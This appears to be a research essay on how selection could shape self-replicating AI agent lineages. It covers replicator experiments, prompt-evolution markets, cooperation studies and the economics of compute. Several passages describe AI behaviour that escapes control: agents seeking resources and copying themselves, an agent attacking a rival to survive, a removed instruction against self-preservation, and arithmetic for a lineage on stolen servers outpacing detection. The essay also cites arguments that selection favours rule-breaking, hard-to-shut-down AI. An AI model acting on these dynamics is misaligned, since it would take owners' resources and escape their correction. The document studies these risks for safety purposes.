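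In their model, each mutation multiplies an individual's reproduction by 1 − s, where s is the damage it does. If individuals start with two offspring each and every mutation reduces that number by 0.5%, the average falls to one after about 138 mutations, because 2 × 0.995¹³⁸ ≈ 1. The mutation rate matters most. In one set of simulations, doubling it cut the time to extinction by slightly more than half. Unlike the error threshold, meltdown depends on chance losses, so small populations melt down sooner. Hintze's populations had only 100 members. The software refilled them every generation, so the damage showed up as a falling share of working models until none were left.

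Agents that inherit text have some protection from meltdown. A lineage that keeps old versions of its files can restore a lost instruction, and one that borrows skills from other agents has a rough equivalent of sex. Weights are harder to repair because finding which ones to restore requires comparing the whole file with an earlier copy.

Meltdown explains the extinctions better than it explains the stalled accuracy. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (Mawass, Matheson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes meltdown from "mutational drought", in which a shrinking population produces too few helpful mutations to keep up. The stalled populations did not shrink in the same way, but they too seem to have been short of helpful mutations. About 70% of the text each model wrote was code for copying itself, so a weight change that altered the text was more likely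 to break the copying than to improve the controller. The self-mutator had avoided this by varying only the controller.

### Evolution that ends itself

Twelve of the populations with the highest mutation rate stopped mutating instead of melting down. In each, nearly every working model had come to write a "#" in the middle of the line of code that alters the weights, and Python treats everything after that sign as a comment. The program still loaded the parent's weights and saved them for the child, but it no longer changed them.

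All 12 populations independently arrived at the same two-character change. A model with this change has an immediate advantage because new mutations can't break any of its children. Its descendants take over, and the population ends up making exact copies, which cannot evolve. Clune and colleagues had seen non-mutating programs win in the same way in Avida, but there the researchers had set the mutation rate to zero themselves, whereas these populations reached zero on their own.

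Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

A frozen lineage of agents could carry on while its customers and prices stayed the same, but if a provider changed its terms, the lineage would have no new variants to respond with. Mawass and colleagues found a related effect in their model. When a population was near the smallest size at which it could persist, losing members did nearly as much harm by reducing helpful mutations as by letting harmful ones accumulate. The shortage of helpful mutations usually mattered more when the environment was changing.

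Careful design can keep mutation going. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that generate changes to copies of their own weights and control the size of those changes. The software always adds a little extra noise, so a lineage can lower its mutation rate but never to zero, and can raise it again later. In one test, the networks had to balance a pole on a cart. When the researchers swapped the left and right controls, the populations recovered near-optimal performance within a few generations.

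But the software that Pedersen and colleagues used makes an exact copy of the parent before adding any changes, so a mutation cannot destroy the ability to copy. The software also scores the networks and chooses the parents. Earlier self-copying networks without this protection lost the ability to do their other task after some generations because they copied themselves imperfectly. Together with the self-mutator, these results suggest that inherited weights can evolve if something protects the copying machinery from mutation, though in both cases a person designed that protection.

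### Would larger models tolerate mutation better?

Hintze's weight-copying models were far smaller than even the smallest commercial language models, and size may change how often a random mutation helps. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of trained models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights and tested the results on mathematics and other tasks. Improvements were very rare among small models but became steadily more common as models grew, and the larger models had many improved versions close to their original weights.

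Gan and Isola turned this into a method that makes up to 5,000 altered versions of a model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. It was competitive with standard training methods. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains without changing the weights, by giving each version of the model a fixed random bias toward some words over others. On one set of mathematics problems, selection and voting among these versions raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the versions had altered weights instead.

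A lineage cannot count on gains from voting, because each copy has to survive on its own answers. The more relevant measurement is how often a single altered model improves, and Dufour and colleagues do not dispute that useful variants may exist near a trained model's weights. Helpful mutations may therefore be less scarce in large models than in Hintze's populations, which seem to have stalled for lack of them. However, Gan and Isola found that changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others, and a self-supporting agent has to be adequate at finding work, doing it, getting paid and keeping a server running. No one tested whether the altered models could still copy themselves.

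### Teaching a child what the parent knows

A full-sized language model cannot write its knowledge into a short program. In the third method, it teaches the child instead. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, with about 600 million weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. First, Hintze trained the model further so that it would recite a suitable program. When run, the program did two things:

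1. It had the parent write a large amount of text without any particular subject.
2. It built a new network with random weights and trained it to predict the next token as the parent would, with regular practice at reciting the program itself.

Children trained on at least a billion tokens could usually recite a working program. At 2 billion tokens, 13 of 16 attempts worked, and 11 of those were exact. Knowledge transferred much less well. Hintze found that children trained on 2 billion tokens kept 36% of their parent's lead over random guessing, averaged over seven tests. If a parent scored 65% on a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, such a child would score about 39%.

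The child lost some abilities more than others. It kept 78% of its parent's lead on one set of science questions and none on a harder set. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with the parent's 79, and did better on the questions its parent had answered most confidently. It solved 39% of easy programming exercises, compared with the parent's 81%, and none of the hard ones. A child learns mostly from what its parent tends to write, so it loses rare knowledge first. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

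More training might not close the gap between child and parent. In the best-fitting curve, the share of the parent's lead that the child kept levelled off at about 41% as the amount of training text grew, but a straight line that kept rising fitted the data about as well.

The test for a working program was also lenient. A program passed if it wrote the right two scripts, even if nobody then trained a model with them. Hintze trained only one grandchild, on the 100 million tokens set by the inherited program, and that model had no working offspring. The experiment shows that a small real model can pass on the instructions for copying itself, but it has not yet produced a lasting lineage.

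Teaching a child with 2 billion tokens takes about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that time, or three days on a high-end gaming card. Using 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and, if the trend holds, the child would answer about 57 of the 100 factual questions. Teaching a population of 100 such children on one gaming card would take about four and a half years.

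Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies is currently infeasible. That is true for a hobbyist, but less clearly true for a company. At the same rental price, a generation of 100 children would need about 1,000 days of H200 time, which would cost $50,000 to $100,000. Sixteen generations, the length of the experiment in which exact copying rose to 92%, would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million. A self-funding lineage of weak agents would have to earn that money, and its members would have lost some of the original model's knowledge.

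### Which models could write a replicator?

Weak models could carry a self-copying program but not write one. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the ancestors. To test whether other models could write one, Hintze gave them a description of the box and up to five attempts, with an error report after each failure. A model succeeded if its program produced a working child and grandchild.

| Models | Number tried | Number that succeeded |
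|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | 5 |
| Open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights | 7 | 2 |
| Compressed models with up to 30 billion weights, run locally | 18 | 0 |

Some of the flagship models failed for reasons other than ability. One was unavailable, and a content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5, even though it had written the other programs as Hintze's coding assistant. Among the local models, the results are firmer for the smaller ones, because those with up to 8 billion weights had ten conversations each and the larger ones had only one.

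The smallest model that succeeded in writing a replicator, Qwen3.6 27B, is 45 times the size of the model in the teaching experiment. No model has yet been both capable enough to write a replicator and small enough to copy by teaching. But a lineage needs a capable model only to write its first program. After that, even a network with about 27,000 weights could copy the program and improve through selection. In these experiments, a strong model used foresight to write the ancestor, and later improvements came from blind selection.

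The box also prompted the models, ran their programs, trained their children and supplied computation without requiring anything in return. In the population experiment, a model could make better use of its 40 trillion operations but had no way to obtain more, so resource seeking could not have evolved. The box denied the models network access and kept each one out of the others' folders. These restrictions were partly for safety, but they also stopped models from simply copying their parent's weight file. On the open internet, models could copy the file, and a lineage that did so would stop evolving.

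### Copying the weights and training the copy

In the untested method, which Hintze calls "Lamarckian self-modification", a model would make an exact copy of its weight file, then fine-tune the copy on texts that it had inherited and slightly changed. The child would start with everything its parent had learned, which would avoid the main drawback of teaching. The changes would be made in text, which tolerates errors better than weights or code do.

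Researchers have already built some of the parts needed for model weights to evolve. Some models write their own training examples and update their weights on them, and some projects merge and mutate the weights of populations of models. Hintze knows of no system in which the training text itself is inherited, mutated and selected.

For an agent on a downloaded model, the inherited text could be its memory files. A lesson about billing early would move from a file the agent reads into weights that affect everything it does. Weak agents may not be able to fine-tune themselves safely, since small models have often broken themselves when they edited their own weights. If most rounds of fine-tuning do some harm, the lineage could also freeze as the 12 populations did.

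## Can selection change agents that do not know they are being selected?

Selection among agent files can greatly change agents that do not know about it. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this with simulated markets in October 2026.

Each run of their experiment lasted 25 rounds and began with 20 agents, whose system prompts were reworded versions of a two-sentence original. In every round, all 20 agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer. The researchers ran two markets and a control without selection, ten times each.

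| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any answer | 100 units | 100 units | None |
| Charges | 500 units for a wrong answer | 1 unit for each token written | None |
| Agents removed | Those with a balance below zero | Those with a balance below zero | Two at random each round |
| Parent of each new agent | One of the five most profitable | One of the five most profitable | Any agent |

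Agents in the two markets started with 1,000 units. A new agent inherited only its parent's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also did the arithmetic, rewrote that prompt, following an instruction to vary it that did not mention the market.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with living descendants | Largest lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
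| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

The surviving prompts suited their markets. In the accuracy market, they contained lines such as "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they contained "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

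Only the accuracy market became profitable. The average agent there lost 215 units a round at 37% accuracy and gained 70 at 94%. In the token market, the average loss shrank from 209 units a round to 60. That population adapted but did not become self-sustaining, because it survived on the additional 1,000 units the software gave every new agent. The accuracy market's profit depended on free computing. If its agents had paid the token market's price for their 443 tokens, they would have lost 373 units a round.

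The researchers chose to reward accuracy in one market and short answers in the other, so those two changes resemble breeding. The collapse in accuracy is closer to blind selection because no rule rewarded wrong answers. But it did not surprise the researchers, who had picked arithmetic because they knew that models tend to answer more accurately when they write out their working.

### Correlated traits

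When selection acts on one trait, correlated traits change with it. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in token use therefore statistically account for about two thirds of the differences in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

The correlation was 0.78 even in the populations without selection, so it comes from the base model, not from selection. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode, so it could work through a problem only in the text of its answer. A prompt that told it not to write out its working therefore saved tokens but left it to guess.

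The breeder's equation extends to traits that are not selected directly. Selection on one trait changes another to the extent that the same inherited differences affect both, but the size of the effect can change as selection proceeds. In the accuracy market and the control, accuracy rose by 40 to 44 percentage points for every 100 extra tokens. In the token market, accuracy fell by only 18 points for every 100 fewer tokens, probably because it started at 37% and had little room to fall.

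Accuracy could collapse only because the token market paid for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues expect agents that do poor work to be less successful where customers check it, but they point out that some customers can't check and others don't bother.

### Could resource seeking spread as a by-product?

Resource seeking could spread in the same way without anyone rewarding it. The experiment did not test this inference because its agents had no way to obtain more computing power.

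Suppose customers hire the agents that finish the most jobs. An instruction like "never leave a job unfinished" might make an agent finish more jobs and also buy more server time whenever a job runs long. Customers reward only the finished jobs, but the habit of buying server time spreads with the instruction, as long as the extra jobs bring in more than the extra server time costs.

The accuracy market offers a faint hint of resource seeking, since its agents used more tokens although only accuracy affected their pay. But their final token use did not differ significantly from the control's, and using more free tokens is different from seeking them out.

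A link between traits can also work against resource seeking. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world, built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, in which language model agents must find food to survive and reproduce. When the prompt encouraged creativity, the agents wrote a lot and neglected food and reproduction. Their populations died out after 108 steps on average, compared with 1,671 under the standard prompt. In a world like this, customers who favoured inventive agents might make resource seeking rarer.

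Researchers could look for such ties before any selection takes place by writing a few hundred varied prompts, running an agent on each, and checking whether the agents that do the paid work best also obtain the most computing power. A strong correlation would suggest that selection for good work could also spread resource seeking.

### Why experiments need a control without selection

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the control, even though the software removed and copied agents at random. The rise was not statistically significant, because its p-value after correction for twelve tests was 0.117, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that some mutation bias is possible. A language model asked to vary a short prompt may tend to add instructions, including instructions to show the working.

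If the bias is real, it changes the picture considerably:

| | Change in accuracy since the first round | Final accuracy compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | +57 points | +27 points |
| Token market | −27 points | −57 points |

Selection seems to have had twice as much effect in the accuracy market as in the token market if we look only at the change over time. Compared with the control, however, its effect was twice as large in the token market, where it had to work against the bias. This comparison is rough because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, against two in the control, so its prompts were rewritten less. Selection therefore probably contributed more than 27 points in the accuracy market.

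Rewriting can also make separate lineages alike, a pattern that biologists often take as a sign of selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, language models rewrote small programs 300 times in a row, with every valid change accepted. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional routine that swaps random pieces of a program did not converge in this way. So if a hundred agent lineages ended up with similar instructions, the cause could be the rewriting model's tendencies rather than selection.

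Repeating an experiment doesn't solve the problem. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), agents running on GPT-4o had to settle on one of two names, "Dog" or "Cat", for the same thing. In groups of eight, chance decided the winner, which varied from run to run. In groups of 800, a slight bias in the model made "Cat" win consistently. A researcher who saw "Cat" win every time might conclude that the name had some advantage, when the cause was the model's bias.

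### Cooperation across generations

An early selection experiment on language model agents shows how hard the results are to interpret without such a control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used populations of 12 agents that played a game of giving:

1. In each of 12 rounds, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount.
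2. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else.
3. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote strategies of their own.
4. The cycle ran for ten generations.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations, which means they gave more. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable change, and GPT-4o agents gave less. In the best run for each model, average donations rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o.

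Selection may have contributed to the rise in donations. In the best Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that were removed in six of the generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This looks like mutation bias, which Vallinder and Hughes said they could not rule out. With such a bias, donations among Claude agents might have risen even if survivors had been chosen at random.

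In a control, researchers would choose the six survivors at random but still tell the new agents that they were reading advice from the best half. That wording needs to stay the same because these agents, unlike those in the arithmetic markets, knew about the selection. Their prompt included the goal of maximising their resources and the rule that the best-performing half would survive. Their strategies were at least partly plans, so the experiment combined selection with guided variation.

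Chance also played a part. Cooperation rose sharply in three of the five Claude runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that a population must start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to grow.

The models they used are now out of date, and the ranking has partly reversed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models it tested.

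Later experiments deal with mutation bias in other ways. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents inherited a choice of base model and an attitude, and each had a 0.25% chance of switching to a random alternative. Large groups still became selfish, and a model's rewriting habits could not have caused this because random switching favours no particular option.

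*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts became uncooperative when selection favoured successful individuals but stayed cooperative when it favoured successful groups. A bias in how the prompts were rewritten would, on its own, have pushed both populations in the same direction.

### Behaviour that agents bring with them

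Agents can also start out with behaviour that looks as if it evolved. Language models first learn to predict a huge amount of mostly human text, a stage called pretraining, and people write a lot about getting food, money and safety.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Agents used one unit of energy to stay still, two to move and 150 to reproduce. They gained 50 units from each energy source and died if they ran out of energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

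The agents foraged and reproduced anyway. In the reproduction test, which used only GPT-4o-mini, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents reproduced when they had little more than the required 150 units, while others saved much more first.

Masumori and Ikegami also tried a harsher test, in which two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

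Every agent had the same system prompt, so although the population of foragers grew, natural selection had no inherited differences in instructions to act on. Masumori and Ikegami instead attribute the foraging to pretraining, arguing that human writing about decisions is full of reasoning about survival.

The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers tested only finished commercial models, which had also gone through later training, so the behaviour could come from either stage. The prompt may also have contributed. Agents read in it that they could reproduce and would die without energy, and a model may simply try the actions on its list.

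In the harsher test, adding a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate from 83% to 17%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about six trials with each prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if a single sentence can make an agent much less aggressive, a rewording that adds or drops such a sentence is a mutation that selection can act on. A behaviour could then originate in training and become common through selection.

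In *OpenLife*, six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks and changed a great deal without any copying. At first they mostly replied to messages, but later they initiated most of their messages themselves. After about a month, the researchers removed a default OpenClaw instruction that told agents "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". They also started describing the agents as artificial life. They think these edits plausibly caused much of the change, but they altered other parts of the system too and cannot separate the effects. In a lineage of OpenClaw agents, a rewording that accidentally dropped the same instruction might make resource seeking more likely.

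Training also affects populations that do have inherited differences. In *TerraLingua*, offspring inherit their parent's personality scores, and each score has a 50% chance of changing slightly. Yet agents shared energy in every version of the experiment, including one without personality scores, so selection on personality isn't needed to explain the sharing. *TerraLingua* attributes the rarity of conflict to the cooperative bias that models acquire in training.

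In a population with several base models, selection can spread the habits that come with one of them. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents without a task fell into patterns that depended on their model, and it attributed these patterns to training on human text. If agents on the cheapest model survived best, that model's habits would spread too, as correlated traits.

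Huynh and colleagues calculated how selection might act on such fixed habits. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a combined 120 units into a shared pool. If they fail, they may lose everything they kept. The researchers measured what five models earned in various combinations, then worked out which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, the model that contributed least did best, because a player who gives less always keeps more than the others in its group. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk of losing everything was moderate or high. Selection could therefore change how a population behaves even if no individual model adapts.

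### How to separate training from selection

The possible causes predict different patterns for a behaviour such as buying spare computing power.

| Main cause | First generation | Later generations, copied at random | Later generations, copied according to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the base model | Already common | Still common | Still common |
| Mutation bias | Rare | More common | More common, to a similar degree |
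| Selection | Rare | No consistent trend | More common |

To tell them apart, researchers would measure how much computing power the founding agents obtain before any copying. They would then compare populations in which agents are copied according to income with a control in which agents are copied at random. The control would have the same founders, rewriting model and number of replacements per round.

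At the end of the experiment, researchers would put files from the first and last generations into new accounts with equal funds and similar customers. Otherwise, later agents might do better only because they had already built up savings or a client list.

Further comparisons could show what training contributes. Researchers could run the same files on a different base model to see whether the behaviour depends on the original one. With an open-weight model, they could compare the pretrained-only version with the finished version. They could also replace suggestive action names like "reproduce" with neutral labels, so that agents have to learn what each action does.

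Testing agents where resource seeking has no benefit would also help. Huynh and colleagues did this for cooperation by setting the risk of losing everything to zero, so that contributing to the pool could only cost a player money. Four of the five models contributed anyway. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most of them contributed less. A similar test could offer the founding agents extra computing power, at a price, for a job that doesn't need it. If many of them bought it, the tendency to seek resources would have been present before selection began.

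## Does selection favour taking more compute?

Selection favours acquiring more computing power only if that eventually leads an agent to leave more viable copies. An agent that buys more computing power than it needs has less money left for copies. The agent's surplus, which is its income minus the cost of keeping itself running, matters most.

Suppose one agent earns 4 units of money a week and spends 3 on its base model and server. A thriftier agent earns 2 and spends 0.5. Each agent pays 3 units to make a copy. Every copy functions, starts with no savings and finds as much work as its parent did. The high earner has 1 unit left each week, so it can afford a copy every three weeks. The thrifty agent has 1.5 left and can afford one every two weeks.

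| Week | High earners | Their total weekly income | Thrifty agents | Their total weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 18 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |

The thrifty lineage wins although each of its members earns half as much as a high earner. A high earner spends 2.5 units more than a thrifty agent but earns only 2 more, so each extra unit spent returns 0.8. The high earner would have won if each extra unit had returned more than 1.

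As a group, the thrifty agents still end up using more computing power. By week 18 their running costs total 256 units a week, compared with 192 for the high earners. Selection can therefore make each agent use less computing power while the lineage as a whole uses more. Monitoring for agents with unusually large bills would have flagged the high earners, whose lineage was losing.

A surplus also has to become working copies:

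viable copies per week = surplus × share spent on copying × share of copies that work ÷ cost of a copy

An agent that saves its entire surplus of 10 leaves no copies. The thrifty agent loses its lead if more than a third of its copies fail while all of the high earner's copies work. That could easily happen if the thrifty agent's costs are low because it runs on a weaker base model. Thrift also doesn't guarantee a surplus, since the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market cut their costs and still lost money.

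### When acquiring more wins

An agent can gain only so much by cutting costs. The thrifty agent already spends only 0.5, so running for free would raise its surplus only from 1.5 to 2, while doubling its income at the same cost would raise it to 3.5. Costs can fall a long way before they reach a floor, as in the Hintze lineage that cut its computation per copy more than 20,000-fold. After that, most further gains have to come from income, and selection favours buying more computing power if the extra power brings in more than it costs.

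Selection can also favour taking computing power because this leaves less for rivals. Suppose two agents each have a surplus of 1.5 and draw on the same small pool of free servers. One spends 0.5 a week occupying a server it doesn't need, which reduces its rival's surplus by 1. The hoarder now has a surplus of 1 and its rival has 0.5, so the hoarder leaves more copies. But if a hundred rivals share the loss, each still has 1.49, and the hoarder leaves fewer copies than any of them. Hoarding should therefore be rare on the open market, where one small agent's purchases barely affect anyone else's supply. It is more likely inside a company that gives its agents a fixed allotment of servers.

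Reserves can carry a lineage through a shortage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose members share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them. Because growth compounds, a lineage that gives up some growth in normal times to limit its losses in bad times can outgrow others in the long run, even if it leaves fewer copies on average.

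Suppose one lineage spends everything on copies. It grows 1.5-fold in a normal month and shrinks to a tenth of its size in a shortage. Another lineage keeps savings, so it grows only 1.3-fold in a normal month but shrinks only to 80% of its size in a shortage. After nine normal months and one shortage, the spenders are 3.8 times as numerous as at the start and the savers 8.5 times. If shortages instead hit a random tenth of the agents every month, the spenders would grow faster, at 1.36-fold a month compared with 1.25-fold for the savers.

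This favours saving money more than renting extra computers, since nobody can store an unused hour of server time. It may not favour a large balance in any single agent, because if scammers often empty agents' wallets, a lineage is safer with its savings spread over many members.

More computing power may also make it easier to earn later, for example if the agent spends it on a better base model that wins better jobs. But the thrifty agent could instead spend 3 units on a copy that brings the lineage another 1.5 units a week, so an upgrade at the same price has to add more than that to be the better purchase. When there are too few customers, a new copy mostly takes work from its relatives. If the copy then adds only 0.2 units a week, an upgrade that adds 0.3 is better.

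We should therefore expect low compute use and rapid copying while there is plenty of unclaimed work, and higher compute use per agent once the market fills up. Ecologists make a similar distinction between r-selection, which favours fast reproduction in uncrowded conditions, and K-selection, which favours competitive ability in crowded ones.

### Other ways to leave more copies

Agents can increase their surplus in several ways, and which one spreads depends on the environment.

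| Route | Why it pays | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Thrift | Less income goes on running costs | Computing is expensive and simple work sells |
| Usefulness to people | Customers pay, and owners restore agents that fail | People can tell good work from bad |
| Attracting attention | Followers donate, or advertisers pay | Audiences are large and reward novelty |
| Living off other agents | Others earn the money or supply the computing | Many similar, trusting agents have money |
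| Taking resources without permission | Somebody else pays the bill | Security is poor and owners notice slowly |

Usefulness seems the safest of these for people, and Lo and Zhao's model gives conditions under which it spreads. Each individual in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. It can put all its resources into further copies (self-directed) or give up a fraction c of them to serve people (useful). People may help an individual by rewarding it in normal times or restoring it after a failure. They help a useful individual with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help.

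If people only restore agents and never reward them, selection favours this share of useful activity:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. A negative result means no useful activity. The first term is the value of usefulness as insurance. The second accounts for help that reaches agents that did nothing for anyone, and the third accounts for the lineage's ability to recover without people.

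The formula gives these results if 2% of generations bring a failure and the service costs 5% of an agent's resources:

| Accuracy of people's help (s) | Self-restoration (h) | Useful activity favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 75% | 0 | None |
| 90% | 0.3 | None |

When agents are paid, selection instead favours full usefulness if the reward, multiplied by 2s − 1, at least covers the cost of the service. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of an agent's normal output of copies would be enough in this example. Customers who check the work before paying therefore create strong selection for usefulness. Selection does not favour a service for its general benefits to humanity, because if the service makes people richer and they then spend more on every kind of agent, the lineage that provided it gains no advantage over its competitors.

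Selection can also stop favouring usefulness. Lo and Zhao find that as AI populations grow, people's limited capacity to restore them covers a smaller share, which weakens the reward for serving people. Checking which agents deserve help also takes effort, and people who skip the checking still get most of its benefit.

When people can't check an agent's work, looking useful may benefit the agent as much as being useful. Hendrycks lists this among the traits that could help an AI spread, along with telling users what they want to hear. An agent that supports itself by attracting attention may not need to finish any work, but it gains less from copying itself. A copy that tells the same jokes competes with the original for the same audience, whereas a copy of a bookkeeping agent can serve a different client. Selection for attention should therefore favour copies that differ from their parents.

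Agents that live off other agents have a similar problem, because they can run short of hosts, as Tierra's parasites did. Agents that share a base model could be unusually good hosts, because a message that tricks one of them into paying for a worthless skill may trick thousands. But the trick stops making money once the victims go broke.

An agent on a stolen server pays no rent, so it can survive on almost no income, but only until the owner notices. If it needs a week to take over another server and owners notice after ten days on average, each agent leaves about 1.4 successors and the lineage grows. If owners notice after five days, each leaves about 0.7 and the lineage dies out. Weak agents are unlikely to break into well-defended machines, but they could use a password that somebody left in a shared file.

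### Stepping stones and gaps

A new strategy can spread only if a lineage can reach it. A population can get there step by step if each small change raises fitness. If several changes bring no benefit until all of them are present, there is a gap in the fitness landscape, and selection alone doesn't carry a population down into it. Harris cites a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher that, without mutation, average fitness only rises.

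Suppose an agent needs five abilities to be independent, and one in a hundred rewordings of its files supplies any particular one. If selection favours each ability by itself, a lineage needs about 100 rewordings for each, or 500 in total. If selection favours the abilities only once all five appear in the same rewording, the lineage needs about 10 billion. A thousand agents that each reworded their files once a week would produce 500 variants in half a week and 10 billion in about 190,000 years.

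Some informed guesses are possible about how much each step towards independence pays.

| Ability | While an owner pays the bills | With no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and finishing paid work | Pays, because owners keep agents that earn | Delays shutdown, and prevents it if income covers costs |
| Paying its own server bill | Pays, because it avoids interruptions | Essential, but useless without income |
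| Keeping a tested backup on another host | Pays if outages are common | Protects the agent but adds to its costs |
| Starting an independent copy | Costs money, and the owner may delete it | Useless unless the copy has funds |
| Funding a copy until it finds customers | Little benefit to the owner | Useless unless the copy can run |

Each of the first three abilities probably gives an agent an advantage by itself, as long as the agent has an owner. The owner therefore provides stepping stones, much as the easier niches did for Cicala and colleagues' programs. An agent without an owner would need to both earn income and pay its bills from the start, so independence is probably much easier to reach from ordinary employment than from nothing.

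The main gap is between the third row and the fourth, because being able to start a copy and being able to fund it help an agent only when it has both abilities. A gap of two abilities is not very wide. On the same assumptions, crossing it takes about 10,000 rewordings, or ten weeks for a thousand agents, although the first agent to cross could still fail through bad luck. An owner could also close the gap by accident. For example, a company that let its agents launch and fund extra copies during busy periods would reward both abilities for ordinary business reasons.

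Real abilities are also less independent than they are in this arithmetic. A single cautious sentence might make an agent both pay its bills and test its backups, which would narrow the gap. A step might also be harmful by itself, as when an agent moves its savings to a wallet it can't yet use reliably. That would make the gap harder to cross, because selection would remove such agents before they acquired the missing ability.

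### When a better base model closes the gap

Agents with the right instructions sometimes fail because they carry them out unreliably. Suppose launching a viable copy takes five steps, and an error in any of them wastes the 3 units needed for the copy. A thrifty agent with a surplus of 1.5 units a week lasts ten weeks on average, so it has 15 units for making copies during its life.

| Reliability of each step | Attempts that succeed | Cost per viable copy | Viable copies in a lifetime |
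|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 39 units | 0.4 |
| 90% | 59% | 5 units | 3.0 |

An agent with 60% reliability leaves fewer than one viable copy, so its lineage dies out. If the provider upgrades the base model and reliability rises to 90%, the same agent leaves about three, with no change to its files. Every lineage that uses the model and has suitable instructions crosses the threshold of one viable copy on the same day, without any evolution.

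A better model may also supply missing abilities. An agent that has never had instructions for testing backups might start testing them because the new model does so by default. The agent would then have an ability that selection might have taken thousands of years to produce, though a provider could take it away by withdrawing the model.

Evolution could still matter after such an upgrade, because selection has time to act on lineages that sustain themselves. But if self-sustaining agents appear shortly after an upgrade, observers should not credit selection with producing them. Running agent files from before the upgrade on the new model would help identify the cause. If those agents also sustain themselves, the new model was the cause.

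### Does competition make AI selfish?

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries promotes the spread of selfish traits in AI systems. He expects this competition to weaken safety measures, leaving natural selection to determine much of what future systems are like. Natural selection, he argues, tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system propagate its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it has any selfish intention.

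In his account, an agent that will break rules when it can get away with it has options that a law-abiding one lacks. An agent that is hard to switch off stays in use longer. An agent with more influence and resources can do more for its users, which encourages others to adopt it.

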